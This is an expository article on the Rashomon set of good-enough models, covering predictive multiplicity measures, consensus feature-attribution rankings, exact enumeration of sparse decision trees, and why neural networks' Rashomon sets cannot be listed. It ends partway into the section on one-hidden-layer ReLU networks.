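# The Rashomon set of neural networks: why it cannot be listed, and whether a few diverse networks can represent it

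## Good-enough models and the Rashomon set

In machine learning, the Rashomon set of a prediction task is the collection of all models in a chosen class that predict almost as well as the best of them. Most tasks have many such models. Two of them can be equally accurate overall but rely on different inputs or make different predictions for the same person. For some simple kinds of model, mathematicians can describe the whole set exactly. For neural networks, the set is far too large to list, which raises the question of whether a few networks, trained to be as different from one another as possible, could represent the rest.

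A model is a function that takes the features of a case, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and returns a prediction. Its weights are adjustable numbers. A linear regression has one per feature, while a large neural network has billions. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are on a dataset, for example by their average squared error, and training is the search for weights that make the loss small. The hypothesis space, or model class, contains every model the search could return, such as every possible setting of the weights of one network architecture. For a network, the search usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, and a number called the random seed fixes both. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) counts the seed among the arbitrary choices in model building, because a developer can learn its effect only by training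 the model and examining the result.

### Breiman's observation

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, took the name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give a court very different accounts of the same violent incident. Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" to mean that many different equations within one class all have errors about as low as the lowest in that class.

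Choosing variables for a linear regression is the easiest example to picture. With 30 candidate variables there are about 140,000 ways to pick five, and in general many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman illustrated this with three such equations, which use fourteen different variables between them. Only variable 8 appears twice, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. A reader would draw a different conclusion from each equation about which variables matter, and could not use the error to choose between them.

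Decision trees and neural networks behaved in the same way. When Breiman removed a random 2 to 3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree (a model that predicts through a sequence of yes-or-no questions) with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time. The runs ended in 32 distinct minima, or low points of the loss, which had about equal test error but each gave a different picture of the data.

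Breiman criticized the habit of fitting one equation and reading it as an account of how nature produced the data. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) restates Breiman's point that an analyst cannot determine which of many equally good models generated the data. Breiman mentioned averaging over many competing models as one possible fix, and left the effect on conclusions as a problem that needed serious attention.

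### The formal definition

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the observation into a definition:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_ref) + ε}

Here F is the model class, L(f) is the loss of a model f, f_ref is a reference model, and the tolerance ε is how much worse than the reference a model can be and still count as good. The Rashomon set R(ε) contains every model in F within this tolerance.

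The reference does not have to be the best model. Fisher and colleagues prefer one chosen in advance, such as a flowchart that a hospital emergency room already uses to predict the severity of injuries. A weaker reference can only enlarge the set, because a model whose loss is at most ε above the best model's is also at most ε above that of any worse model. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) instead uses the model with the lowest training loss. It also defines an "anchored" version of the set, which contains every model whose loss is at most a fixed threshold η. The two versions coincide when η equals L(f_ref) + ε, but a fixed threshold can be so low that no model meets it.

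Definitions also differ in the data used to measure L. Fisher and colleagues start from the expected loss over the whole population, which can't be observed, and estimate it from a sample. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Allocation Multiplicity* that in practice researchers use performance on training data or validation data (held back from training), and that neither has to match performance in use. This possible mismatch is one reason to set ε above zero. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) argue in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that a model slightly worse on the training data may do better in deployment, so the tolerance should be wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best there.

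Researchers usually have only part of R(ε). The empirical Rashomon set is the finite collection of good models that a search or a series of training runs has found. But Fisher and colleagues and Semenova and colleagues use "empirical Rashomon set" for all models that are good on the training data, whether or not they have been found. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) calls the finite collection the "sampled Rashomon set."

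### A set that one formula describes

For linear regression with squared loss, we can describe the Rashomon set completely. For example, a model might predict house prices from floor area and number of rooms. Both features are standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Prices are deviations from the average price, so the model needs only two weights. In this example, the best weights are (0.5, 0.5), the model with these weights is the reference, and ε is 0.1. If the reference model's mean squared error were 2, this tolerance would allow a loss up to 5% higher.

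A step (d₁, d₂) away from the best weights raises the mean squared error by exactly

d₁² + 1.8 d₁d₂ + d₂²

where 1.8 is twice the correlation. The expression has no linear term because the slope of the loss is zero at its minimum. It becomes simpler along the diagonals. Let a = (d₁ − d₂)/√2 be the distance moved in the direction (1, −1)/√2, in which one weight rises as the other falls, and let b = (d₁ + d₂)/√2 be the distance moved in the direction (1, 1)/√2, in which both rise together. The condition for a good model is then

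0.1 a² + 1.9 b² ≤ 0.1

This is an ellipse centered at (0.5, 0.5), with a half-axis of 1 in the first direction and √(0.1/1.9), about 0.23, in the second. It is long and thin because large houses nearly always have many rooms, so a model can shift weight from one feature to the other with little effect on its predictions.

One end of the ellipse's long axis is near (1.207, −0.207), and the model with weights (1.2, −0.2) lies just inside the ellipse. In this model, an extra room lowers the predicted price of a house with a given floor area. The model with weights (−0.2, 1.2) is exactly as good, but in it extra floor area lowers the predicted price for a given number of rooms. Across the ellipse, the weight on rooms ranges from about −0.23 to 1.23. If the two features were uncorrelated, the set would be a disc of radius 0.32, and every good model would give both features a positive weight.

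The disagreement extends to explanations of single predictions. A feature attribution is a set of numbers that measure how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. For a linear model on standardised features, a natural choice is to multiply each feature's value by its weight. The table shows these attributions for a house one standard deviation above average in both area and rooms. It also shows the predicted price of an unusual house that is equally large but one standard deviation below average in rooms.

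| Weights (area, rooms) | Loss above the best | Large house, many rooms: predicted price | Attribution (area, rooms) | Large house, few rooms: predicted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1.0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| (1.2, −0.2) | 0.098 | 1.0 | (1.2, −0.2) | 1.4 |
| (−0.2, 1.2) | 0.098 | 1.0 | (−0.2, 1.2) | −1.4 |

For the ordinary house the three models give one price and three incompatible explanations. For the unusual house even the prices come apart.

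The ellipse contains infinitely many models, and nobody has to list them. Putting a pair of weights into the inequality settles whether it belongs, and a little algebra gives the range of any weight or any prediction. Semenova and colleagues prove the general result for any number of features. They treat ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty of strength C on large weights, and measure loss as a sum over the data instead of an average. With X the table of feature values, I the identity matrix, ŵ the best weights and θ the tolerance, the good weights w are those with

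(w − ŵ)ᵀ(XᵀX + C·I)(w − ŵ) ≤ θ

This is an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional counterpart of an ellipse. Its shape and volume depend on the features and the tolerance but not on the targets. In the example, the house prices determine only the ellipse's position. Semenova and colleagues note that ridge regression is unusual in this respect.

They also define the Rashomon ratio, the share of a model class, by volume or by count, that lies in the Rashomon set. The ellipse has an area of about 0.72. If the class consists of all pairs of weights between −2 and 2, a square of area 16, the ratio is about 4.5%. Widening the limits to −4 and 4 reduces it to 1.1%, although the good models are the same. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless the class is stated, and its absolute size can mislead. For decision trees of depth seven, Semenova and colleagues considered ratios of around 10⁻³⁷% to be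 large. They also warn that a volume measured in weights can change if the same functions are written with different or redundant weights.

### Measuring disagreement between good models

Marx and colleagues define predictive multiplicity in classification as equally good models giving different predictions for the same input. They measure it by comparing good models with a baseline classifier, normally the most accurate one. Ambiguity is the proportion of cases in the data for which at least one good model's prediction differs from the baseline's. Discrepancy is the largest proportion of cases for which any single good model's prediction differs from the baseline's.

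Ambiguity and discrepancy can differ widely, even with a tolerance of zero. A small example from the paper has 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square, with positive labels at two opposite corners and negative labels at the other two. No straight line separates the labels, and the best linear classifiers get 75 points right. There are four of these, each wrong at a different corner. Any two of them disagree at exactly two corners, so the discrepancy is 50%. But at every corner at least one of the other three disagrees with the baseline, so the ambiguity is 100%.

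Accuracy does limit how much good models can disagree. When there are only two possible labels, two classifiers can disagree on a case only if one of them is wrong about it, and Marx and colleagues derive from this that discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. The example reaches that limit, since twice 25% is 50%. They also studied criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica had gathered to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. A linear classifier only 1% less accurate than the best one contradicted it for over 17% of individuals, and the predictions for 44% depended on which good model was chosen. They computed these figures with integer programming, which searches the full set of linear classifiers. They caution that counting conflicts over a sample of models may underestimate how much good models disagree, because the sample leaves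 some of them out.

Many classifiers return a probability instead of a class label. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapts both measures to these classifiers by counting a conflict only when the predicted probability changes by at least a chosen threshold δ. It also defines the viable prediction range of a case, which runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any good model assigns to it. The same range can be computed for the house prices. It is 0.68 to 1.32 for the large house with many rooms and −1.41 to 1.41 for the one with few rooms.

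*Rashomon Capacity* defines a measure of the same name, which also scores a single input and handles any number of classes. It uses the idea of channel capacity from information theory, treating the choice of a good model as the message sent and the predicted class as the signal received. The capacity is the largest number of bits about the choice of model that a receiver could recover from the class, and the score is 2 raised to that number. The score equals 1 when all good models assign the same probabilities, and it equals the number of classes when, for every class, some good model is certain of it. Because it uses probabilities, it is less sensitive to small shifts than measures that count conflicting predictions, such as ambiguity and discrepancy. In experiments with 100 sampled models, those two measures were high largely because the classifiers often gave competing classes similar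 scores, so a slight shift was enough to change the predicted class.

Adding models to the set cannot lower any of these four measures. Their values on an empirical Rashomon set are therefore lower bounds, and finding more good models may raise them.

### Why one good model is not enough

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model to predict loan default from 23 features of credit history, using data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Boosted trees (which combine many small decision trees) reached a test accuracy of 72.3%, logistic regression 73.1%, and a two-layer additive risk model 73.8%. Each model's accuracy varied by two percentage points or more between test samples, so the ranking is weak evidence that any one of them is more accurate than the others.

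They then measured how much each model relied on a feature by scrambling that feature and recording how much the loss rose, a method from Fisher and colleagues. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of the additive model by 1%. Scrambling the share of revolving credit in use raised the loss of the logistic regression by 23% and left the additive model's loss unchanged. The additive model thus predicts default well without relying on that share, but a lender who examined only the logistic regression might conclude that no model can.

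## Keeping only what all good models agree on

If several equally accurate models give a lender different explanations of the same loan decision, the lender could pick one explanation, average them all, or report only what they have in common. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2023) takes the last approach, keeping a statement about feature attributions only if it is true of every model in the Rashomon set. Such a statement might be that income counted in an applicant's favor, or that income mattered more than age. It can describe a single prediction or a model's behavior over a whole dataset.

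The rule also prevents "x-hacking", in which an analyst chooses, from equally good models, the one whose explanation suits a purpose (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026, *Equally Good, Yet Different*). An analyst who can report only what all good models agree on gains nothing by switching models.

### Why the result is a partial order

Each model ranks all the features from largest attribution to smallest. The consensus rule keeps "A matters more than B" only if A is above B in every model's ranking. If B is also above C in every ranking, then A is above C in every ranking, and the remaining comparisons can never contradict one another. These comparisons form a partial order, in which some pairs of features may be incomparable, meaning that their order is not the same in every ranking.

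*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) has convenient figures for trying out the rule. Li generated 10,000 artificial credit scores from a linear formula with four features, trained a series of low-error models on them, and computed attributions with SHAP, a widely used method (Lundberg and Lee, 2017).

| Feature | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Multi-layer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
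|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Utilization | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

All five models rank inquiries first and history second. Three of them put utilization above delinquencies and two do the opposite, so the consensus rule leaves that pair incomparable. The partial order keeps the other five of the six pairs. Li presents the table as evidence that equally accurate models can disagree even about the order of the features, but these models disagree about only one pair.

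Laberge and colleagues also prove that every relation in their partial orders holds in the rankings that existing approaches produce. This is easy to see for positive attributions, because if A's attribution is larger than B's in every good model, it is also larger in whichever model an analyst picks and on average. The consensus rule therefore removes comparisons from the usual rankings but never reverses them.

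### Five networks and a false ranking

Averaging explanations can produce a wrong ranking of features, as a toy example in the preprint *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) shows. Laberge and colleagues trained five small neural networks, which had test errors between 0.47 and 0.62 and gave different explanations. Two of the features had symmetric roles in the problem, so a correct explanation would not rank one above the other, but the average of the five explanations did.

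This is expected from averaging, because each network's attributions are off by an amount that depends on its training run, and five such errors almost never cancel exactly. Suppose that A's attribution minus B's is 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.1 in five networks. The mean is 0.06, which ranks A above B, though two of the five networks rank B higher and a sixth could change the sign of the mean. A reader who sees only the averaged ranking cannot distinguish this case from one in which all five differences are close to 0.06. Under the consensus rule, A and B are incomparable if even two networks order them differently.

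The worst of the five networks has an error about a third higher than the best, so all five belong to one Rashomon set only if the tolerance is at least 0.15 in the same units. A stricter tolerance would exclude the weaker networks, and some of the disagreement might disappear with them.

### Checking a whole set without listing it

For their main experiments, Laberge and colleagues chose three model classes in which they could check a statement against the whole Rashomon set, or a large and well-defined part of it. The classes were additive models (which add up a separate function of each feature), kernel ridge regression (a version of ridge regression that can fit curves) and random forests (which average the predictions of many decision trees).

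The house-price regression shows how such a check can work. Its Rashomon set is an ellipse, and the attributions are linear in the weights. When the good models are those with (w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) ≤ θ, any weighted sum cᵀw of the weights takes exactly the values in the range

cᵀŵ ± √(θ · cᵀM⁻¹c)

A house that is two standard deviations above average in floor area and one above average in rooms has attributions of 2w₁ for area and w₂ for rooms. The gap between them is 2w₁ − w₂, so c is (2, −1). In the best model the gap is 0.5 in favor of area. With the tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives a range from about −1.63 to 2.63 across the infinitely many good models. Some good models therefore put area ahead and others put rooms ahead, so the two features are incomparable for this house.

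For random forests, Laberge and colleagues trained 1,000 trees and considered every forest that contains at least 798 of them. There are more than 10²¹⁷ such forests, but they can be checked without building each one, because a forest's SHAP values are the averages of its trees' SHAP values. To check whether A's attribution exceeds B's in every forest, one can subtract B's from A's for each tree and average the 798 lowest differences. That average is the difference in the forest least favorable to A, because adding any of the remaining trees could only raise it. If it is positive, A's attribution exceeds B's in all the forests.

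Perfect consensus among these forests is a much weaker requirement than perfect consensus among the trees. If the difference between A and B had the same size in every tree and only its sign varied, up to 398 of the 1,000 trees could put B ahead and every forest would still put A ahead. Any two forests also share at least 596 trees, and all the trees come from one training procedure, so forests built from other trees might disagree with some of what these forests agree on.

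Explaining the 1,000 trees on 2,000 inputs took about an hour, or roughly 560 single-tree explanations per second. This was fast because an algorithm can compute a tree's exact SHAP values by following its branches. General neural networks have no comparable shortcut.

### What it costs to explain many networks

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the d features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for one input and its average prediction. For a subset S of the features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep the values they have in that input and all the others take their values from rows of background data. The attribution of feature i is

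φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other features. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins S. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering. For a linear model on standardised features, the formula reduces to each feature's value times its weight, the attribution used for the house prices.

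An exact calculation needs v for all 2ᵈ subsets, and each v is an average over the background rows. The total number of times that a computer must run a network is therefore

models × inputs × 2ᵈ × background rows

*Partial Order in Chaos* uses 12 features, 500 background rows and 2,000 inputs. Twelve features have 4,096 subsets, so one attribution takes 4,096 × 500, or about 2 million, runs of the network. The table assumes hardware that can run a small network a million times per second.

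| Networks | Features | Runs for 2,000 inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4.1 billion | 1.1 hours |
| 5 | 12 | 20 billion | 5.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 | 4.1 trillion | 47 days |
| 1 | 30 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 34 years |

Computing time grows in proportion to the number of models, so explaining five networks instead of 1,000 always cuts it by a factor of 200. But it grows exponentially with the number of features, however few networks are used. In practice, analysts estimate Shapley values from a sample of the subsets. Using 100 of the 4,096 subsets would shrink the 47 days to a little over one. Each estimate then contains random error, though, which can reverse the order of two features with similar attributions. Since one reversal is enough to discard a comparison, such errors would remove true comparisons, and more of them as the number of networks grows.

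### The suggestion for neural networks

Neural networks are not among the three tractable classes. Laberge and colleagues describe a network's Rashomon set as too large to estimate. An analyst could instead train many networks and explain each one, but the result may not be worth the effort. They suggest that a few models, trained to be as diverse as possible, might be enough, but they leave testing this idea to future work.

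The consensus rule makes it somewhat plausible that a few diverse networks could represent the whole set. A statement is ruled out if it fails in even one good model, so adding models that rank the features the same way takes more computation without changing the result. In Li's table, for example, the random forest and the convolutional network alone would give the same partial order as all five models. The ideal small group would contain a counterexample to every statement that fails somewhere in the Rashomon set. Training for diversity is an attempt to find those counterexamples, but a statement that holds in five networks can still fail in a sixth.

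The suggestion does not specify how the networks should differ. For example, rewarding different predictions on large houses with many rooms during training would not separate the house-price models that agree on the price of such a house but conflict in their attributions. The networks must also stay within the tolerance, because an inaccurate network cannot refute a claim about what all good models agree on.

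### One exception in a thousand

Perfect consensus discards the comparison between A and B even if 999 good models put A above B and only one puts B above A. Laberge and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but keep the strict rule. As an alternative, they cite *Predicting Partial Orders*, by Cheng, Rademaker and colleagues. That paper had considered perfect consensus for rankings from a group of models and found it too strong, since it would leave most pairs incomparable.

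*Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) reports how far similarly accurate models for understanding street scenes agree on the ranking of all their features, using Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. The average was 0.32 for models based on pairs of objects and 0.07 for graph neural networks. A partial order that all the graph neural networks support would therefore probably contain very few comparisons.

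Majority voting can produce cycles, as the Marquis de Condorcet found in elections in the 18th century. Suppose three models rank three features as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority's comparisons don't form an order. To avoid this, Cheng and colleagues search for the lowest level of support at which no cycles remain. They also add any comparison that follows from the others. If A is above B and B is above C, they put A above C even when that comparison's own support falls short.

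A high enough support threshold rules out cycles in advance. Cheng and Hüllermeier's *Label Ranking with Partial Abstention using Ensemble Learning* concludes that any threshold above two thirds is enough, but its proof covers only cycles of three items. Ten models whose rankings of ten features are rotations of one another produce a cycle in which every comparison has 90% support. In general, no ranking can satisfy every comparison in a cycle of m features, so each model violates at least one of the m comparisons, and at least one comparison has support of 1 − 1/m or less. With 12 features, a threshold above 11/12, or about 92%, therefore excludes all cycles. Condorcet's problem is a reason to require more than a simple majority, but it doesn't justify requiring unanimity, which would let one model in 1,000 block a comparison among 12 features.

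A better defense of perfect consensus is that a single counterexample, however it was found, shows that good models disagree, provided the model is within the tolerance. A vote count is harder to interpret, because the Rashomon set of a network is infinite and the share of it that supports a statement depends on how one measures volume. If an analyst trains 1,000 networks from random seeds and 999 support the statement, that count describes what the training procedure tends to find. The one exception may belong to a large group of good models that the procedure rarely reaches. The count is even less informative when the networks are trained to differ, because that training seeks out unusual models.

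Where the true ranking is known, the evidence suggests that requiring more models to agree makes the kept comparisons more accurate. Cheng and Hüllermeier trained groups of ten models to rank class labels and scored the comparisons they kept from −1 (all wrong) to 1 (all right). On a dataset about wine, the score rose from 0.918 when 70% of the models had to agree to 0.995 when all ten did. On a harder dataset about vowels, it rose from 0.436 to 0.563, so unanimous groups still made many mistakes. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found a similar limit for neural networks that classify medical images. Small groups of networks that gave a diagnosis only when all members agreed were generally more accurate and more stable than single networks, but some chest X-rays were still consistently misclassified. In Li's credit data, however, requiring all five models to agree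 discards a true comparison. The true formula ranks utilization slightly above delinquencies, and so do three of the five models, so a majority vote would have kept that comparison.

Other researchers combine or summarize the explanations. Li uses language models to write a set of explanations and aggregates them into a final one. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes methods that report the range or distribution of a feature's importance across the Rashomon set instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The range is as sensitive to one extreme model as perfect consensus is. A distribution is less sensitive, but it again requires deciding how much weight to give each model.

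### The choice of tolerance

Every consensus statement also depends on ε, and Laberge and colleagues have no settled way to choose it. Raising ε admits more models, so it can remove consensus statements but never add them. In the house-price example, "floor area raises the predicted price of a large house" holds for every good model if ε is below about 0.047. For the house that is two standard deviations above average in area and one above average in rooms, all good models agree that area matters more than rooms only if ε is below about 0.0055. If the best model's mean squared error is 2, these limits are increases of 2.4% and 0.28%. An analyst who allows a 1% increase can therefore report the first statement but not the second, and the data do not determine whether 1% is the right limit.

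One approach counts two models as equally good if the test data show no clear difference between their error rates. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* does this by comparing 95% confidence intervals for the error rates of 50 networks. For the ConvNeXt architecture, the best network got 0.6% of 3,421 blood cell images wrong, and the method admits networks with error rates up to 1.3%. On a breast ultrasound dataset with only 156 test images, the best ConvNeXt network got 10.9% wrong, and the limit is 23.7%. Because the test set is small, a network that makes twice as many mistakes as the best one can enter the Rashomon set, and under perfect consensus its disagreement alone could exclude any statement.

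Another approach is to set the tolerance ε by its effect on a later task. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) uses the good models to decide which cases a person should label next. In one example, the average test accuracy of the models in the set rose until ε reached 0.016 and then fell. The paper recommends choosing ε on held-out data, then making it slightly larger than the value that works best there. Explanations have no equivalent score to maximize, because the true attributions are usually unknown.

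How to choose the tolerance ε remained an open question in November 2026, when *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) still offered two options, a practically acceptable loss of accuracy or statistical tests of whether models can be told apart. Analysts can at least show how much their results depend on ε. Woźnica and colleagues repeated their analysis of two automated model-building packages, AutoGluon and H2O, at seven tolerances from 1% to 25% of the best score. For each set of good models, they found the feature that ranked among the most important in the largest share of models, and measured how far that share fell short of 100%. Across 28 datasets, H2O's models agreed less than AutoGluon's at every tolerance, so that comparison does not depend on the choice of ε.

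More data can reduce disagreement among good models. *Can we Agree?* (2023) found that the explanations of diverse good models converged as the sample grew and, with enough data, allowed a consensus. Larger test sets also narrow the confidence intervals. If the tolerance is based on those intervals, it shrinks too, which excludes some models that would otherwise have kept a statement from being unanimous.

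## Listing every good decision tree, and why networks cannot be listed

The consensus rule is easiest to apply when an analyst can check a statement against a complete list of the good models. Computers can produce such a list for only a few kinds of model, including small decision trees. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to do this for these trees.

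The questions in a decision tree lead each case to a leaf, which holds the prediction. A tree of depth at most d on p yes-or-no features is either a single leaf or a question about one of the p features, followed by two smaller trees that use the other p − 1. Ignoring the labels at the leaves, the number of possible trees is therefore

T(d, p) = 1 + p · T(d − 1, p − 1)²

with T(0, p) = 1. Working upwards, T(1, 17) is 18, T(2, 18) is 5,833, T(3, 19) is about 646 million, and T(4, 20) is about 8.4 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a million trees per second would need about 265,000 years to get through all the trees of depth four on 20 features. A complete list is possible only if the search can rule out most trees without building them.

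### How TreeFARMS rules trees out

TreeFARMS scores a tree by its objective, which is the share of training cases it misclassifies plus a penalty λ for each leaf. The penalty favors sparse trees (those with few leaves). A tree is good if its objective is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest possible objective, where ε is the tolerance. To set this limit, TreeFARMS first finds the lowest objective with an existing optimizer, GOSDT.

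Suppose λ is 0.01, the best objective is 0.30 and ε is 10%, so the limit is 0.33. The search builds trees piece by piece, and in a partial tree some leaves are final while others may still split. Take a partial tree with five leaves whose final leaves already misclassify 29% of all cases. Even if the unfinished part makes no mistakes, the objective will be at least 0.29 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.34, which is over the limit. More splits would add leaves and could not undo the errors in the final ones. TreeFARMS can therefore discard this partial tree and every tree that could grow from it.

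A tighter bound uses cases that have identical features but different labels. Every tree gives such cases the same prediction, so it must misclassify some of them. If the final leaves misclassify 26% of cases, the first bound is 0.31 and the search keeps the partial tree. But if unavoidable errors in the unfinished leaves add another 3%, the bound rises to 0.34 and the search discards it. The search also looks one split ahead. A partial tree with a bound of 0.325 may itself be good, but another split would add at least one leaf and raise the bound to 0.335, so none of its extensions can be good.

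These bounds never remove a good tree, so the final list is complete. Xin and colleagues had to switch off two other bounds in GOSDT that work when searching for the single best tree but could remove trees that are nearly as good.

### Storing millions of trees

A tree makes a whole number of errors, so the objective can take only about as many values as there are training cases. Huge numbers of trees therefore have the same objective value. TreeFARMS groups subtrees that handle the same cases and have the same objective value, then builds larger trees from pointers to these groups.

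Xin and colleagues illustrate this with an example of ten cases, where a good tree has an objective of at most 0.40. The first question divides the cases into two halves, whose objectives are added together. The left half can end in a leaf with objective 0.30, either of two subtrees with 0.20, or either of two with 0.10. The right half can end in a leaf with 0.20 or either of two subtrees with 0.10. This makes 5 × 3 = 15 complete trees, but only 3 × 2 = 6 sums to check. Only 0.30 + 0.20 exceeds the limit. The other five sums cover 14 good trees, which the algorithm stores as three groups with objectives of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20.

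Each group also includes a count of its trees, so a computer can use a random number to pick a good tree without listing them all. This helps when the set is too large for memory. The COMPAS reoffending data, for example, have about 10¹² good trees when λ is 0.005 and the tolerance is 15%.

### Set sizes and run times

The table shows results for five datasets with λ = 0.01. The tolerance is 15% for the voting records and 10% for the other datasets. Each tree count is the run time multiplied by the reported number of trees per second.

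| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | Good trees | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk2 (an artificial benchmark) | 169 | 11 | 106 million | 46 seconds |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 12 | 265,000 | 3 seconds |
| Expensive-restaurant coupons | 1,417 | 15 | 440 million | 5 minutes |
| FICO credit risk | 10,459 | 17 | 81,000 | 64 minutes |
| Congressional voting records | 435 | 32 | 1 | 17 seconds |

Listing time depends more on how early the bounds take effect than on how many good trees there are. The credit data took twelve times as long as the restaurant data but produced only a tiny fraction as many trees. For the voting records, the Rashomon set contains only one tree.

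Xin and colleagues ran several ordinary methods of generating varied trees for the same amount of time. On Monk2, a Bayesian sampling method found 488 distinct trees, while other methods, such as fitting trees to random subsets of the data, found around 20,000. Most of the trees from all these methods were not good enough to belong to the set. Xin and colleagues could tell how little of the set these methods found only because they had the complete list.

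With the list, an analyst can also compute exactly how much the good trees rely on each feature. In a dataset on whether people would accept a coupon for a bar, the two most important features in all the good trees, at a tolerance of 5%, described how often a person goes to bars. Xin and colleagues also prove that if an analyst removes K of the n cases, the new best tree is already in the old Rashomon set as long as the tolerance ε is at least 2K / (n × the best objective). With a best objective of 0.30, a tolerance of 6.7% is enough for the removal of any 1% of the cases.

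### Faster and larger lists

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents SORTD, an algorithm that lists the good trees in order, starting with the best. SORTD keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a split. If the left subtrees have objectives of 0.10 and 0.40 and the right subtrees have 0.10 and 0.32, the lowest combined objective is 0.20 and the next is 0.42. An analyst can stop after any number of trees and know that no better one is missing, so they don't need to choose a tolerance in advance. On 30 benchmark datasets, SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

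*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAXIS, an algorithm that is much faster but is not guaranteed to find every good tree. To judge a split, PRAXIS uses a quick method to finish the tree on both sides, and it drops the split if the result is over the limit. It can therefore wrongly drop a split if the quick method misses a better way to finish the tree. The next table compares the three algorithms on trees of depth five, with λ at 0.02 and a tolerance of 3%. "Unfinished" means the algorithm needed more than 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory.

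| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 1,224,158 | 27 | 13 seconds | 6 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Adult | 48,842 | 209 | unfinished | 16 hours | 4.5 minutes |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | unfinished | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | unfinished | unfinished | 40 minutes |

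TreeFARMS finished only four of the 24 datasets in this comparison, though it beat SORTD on three of those four. Where an exact list was available, PRAXIS recovered at least 98% of it on average. RESPLIT, an earlier approximate method from *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), did much worse on the hardest problems. On the Churn data, PRAXIS found more than a million trees better than RESPLIT's best tree.

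Even 98% of the trees is not enough for the consensus rule, because a statement that holds in every tree PRAXIS returns could still fail in one of the missing 2%.

TreeFARMS and SORTD accept only yes-or-no features, so an analyst must first replace a feature such as income with a few questions, such as whether income is above 50,000. The exact lists are complete only for trees built from those questions. Heile, McTavish and colleagues removed this restriction in *ArborEnum* (August 2026) and found that coarse questions can hide many good trees, important features and conflicting predictions.

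Income has infinitely many possible cut-offs, but those that divide the training cases in the same way are interchangeable during training. This leaves a finite number, often thousands, and ArborEnum can skip many of them because they are in order. In one example, a tree's errors and leaf penalties can total at most 75, and the best trees for one cut-off total 85. Moving the cut-off past eight cases can change at most eight predictions, so the total would still be at least 77, and the algorithm can skip the new cut-off too. Moving it past twelve cases could lower the total to 73, so the algorithm must check that cut-off.

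### Additive models

Some sets that nobody can list can still be described usefully. An additive model sums a separate contribution from each feature, and the sizes of these contributions are set by continuous weights, so the good models cannot be listed one by one. Once the features are fixed, the good models form a region around the best one, like the ellipse of house-price models. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) approximates this region with an ellipsoid and does the same for many choices of features. A user can then search the ellipsoids for a model that meets an extra condition, such as predicted risk that never falls as debt rises.

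An ellipsoid suits these models because their loss has one minimum for each choice of features, and a smooth loss is roughly quadratic near a minimum. The loss of a neural network can have many minima, as Breiman showed when he found 32, and an ellipsoid around one of them gives no information about the others.

### What goes wrong for networks

Consider a network with one layer of h hidden units and a single output:

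f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Each hidden unit j computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a bias bⱼ, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the output by an outgoing weight vⱼ. Such units are called ReLU units.

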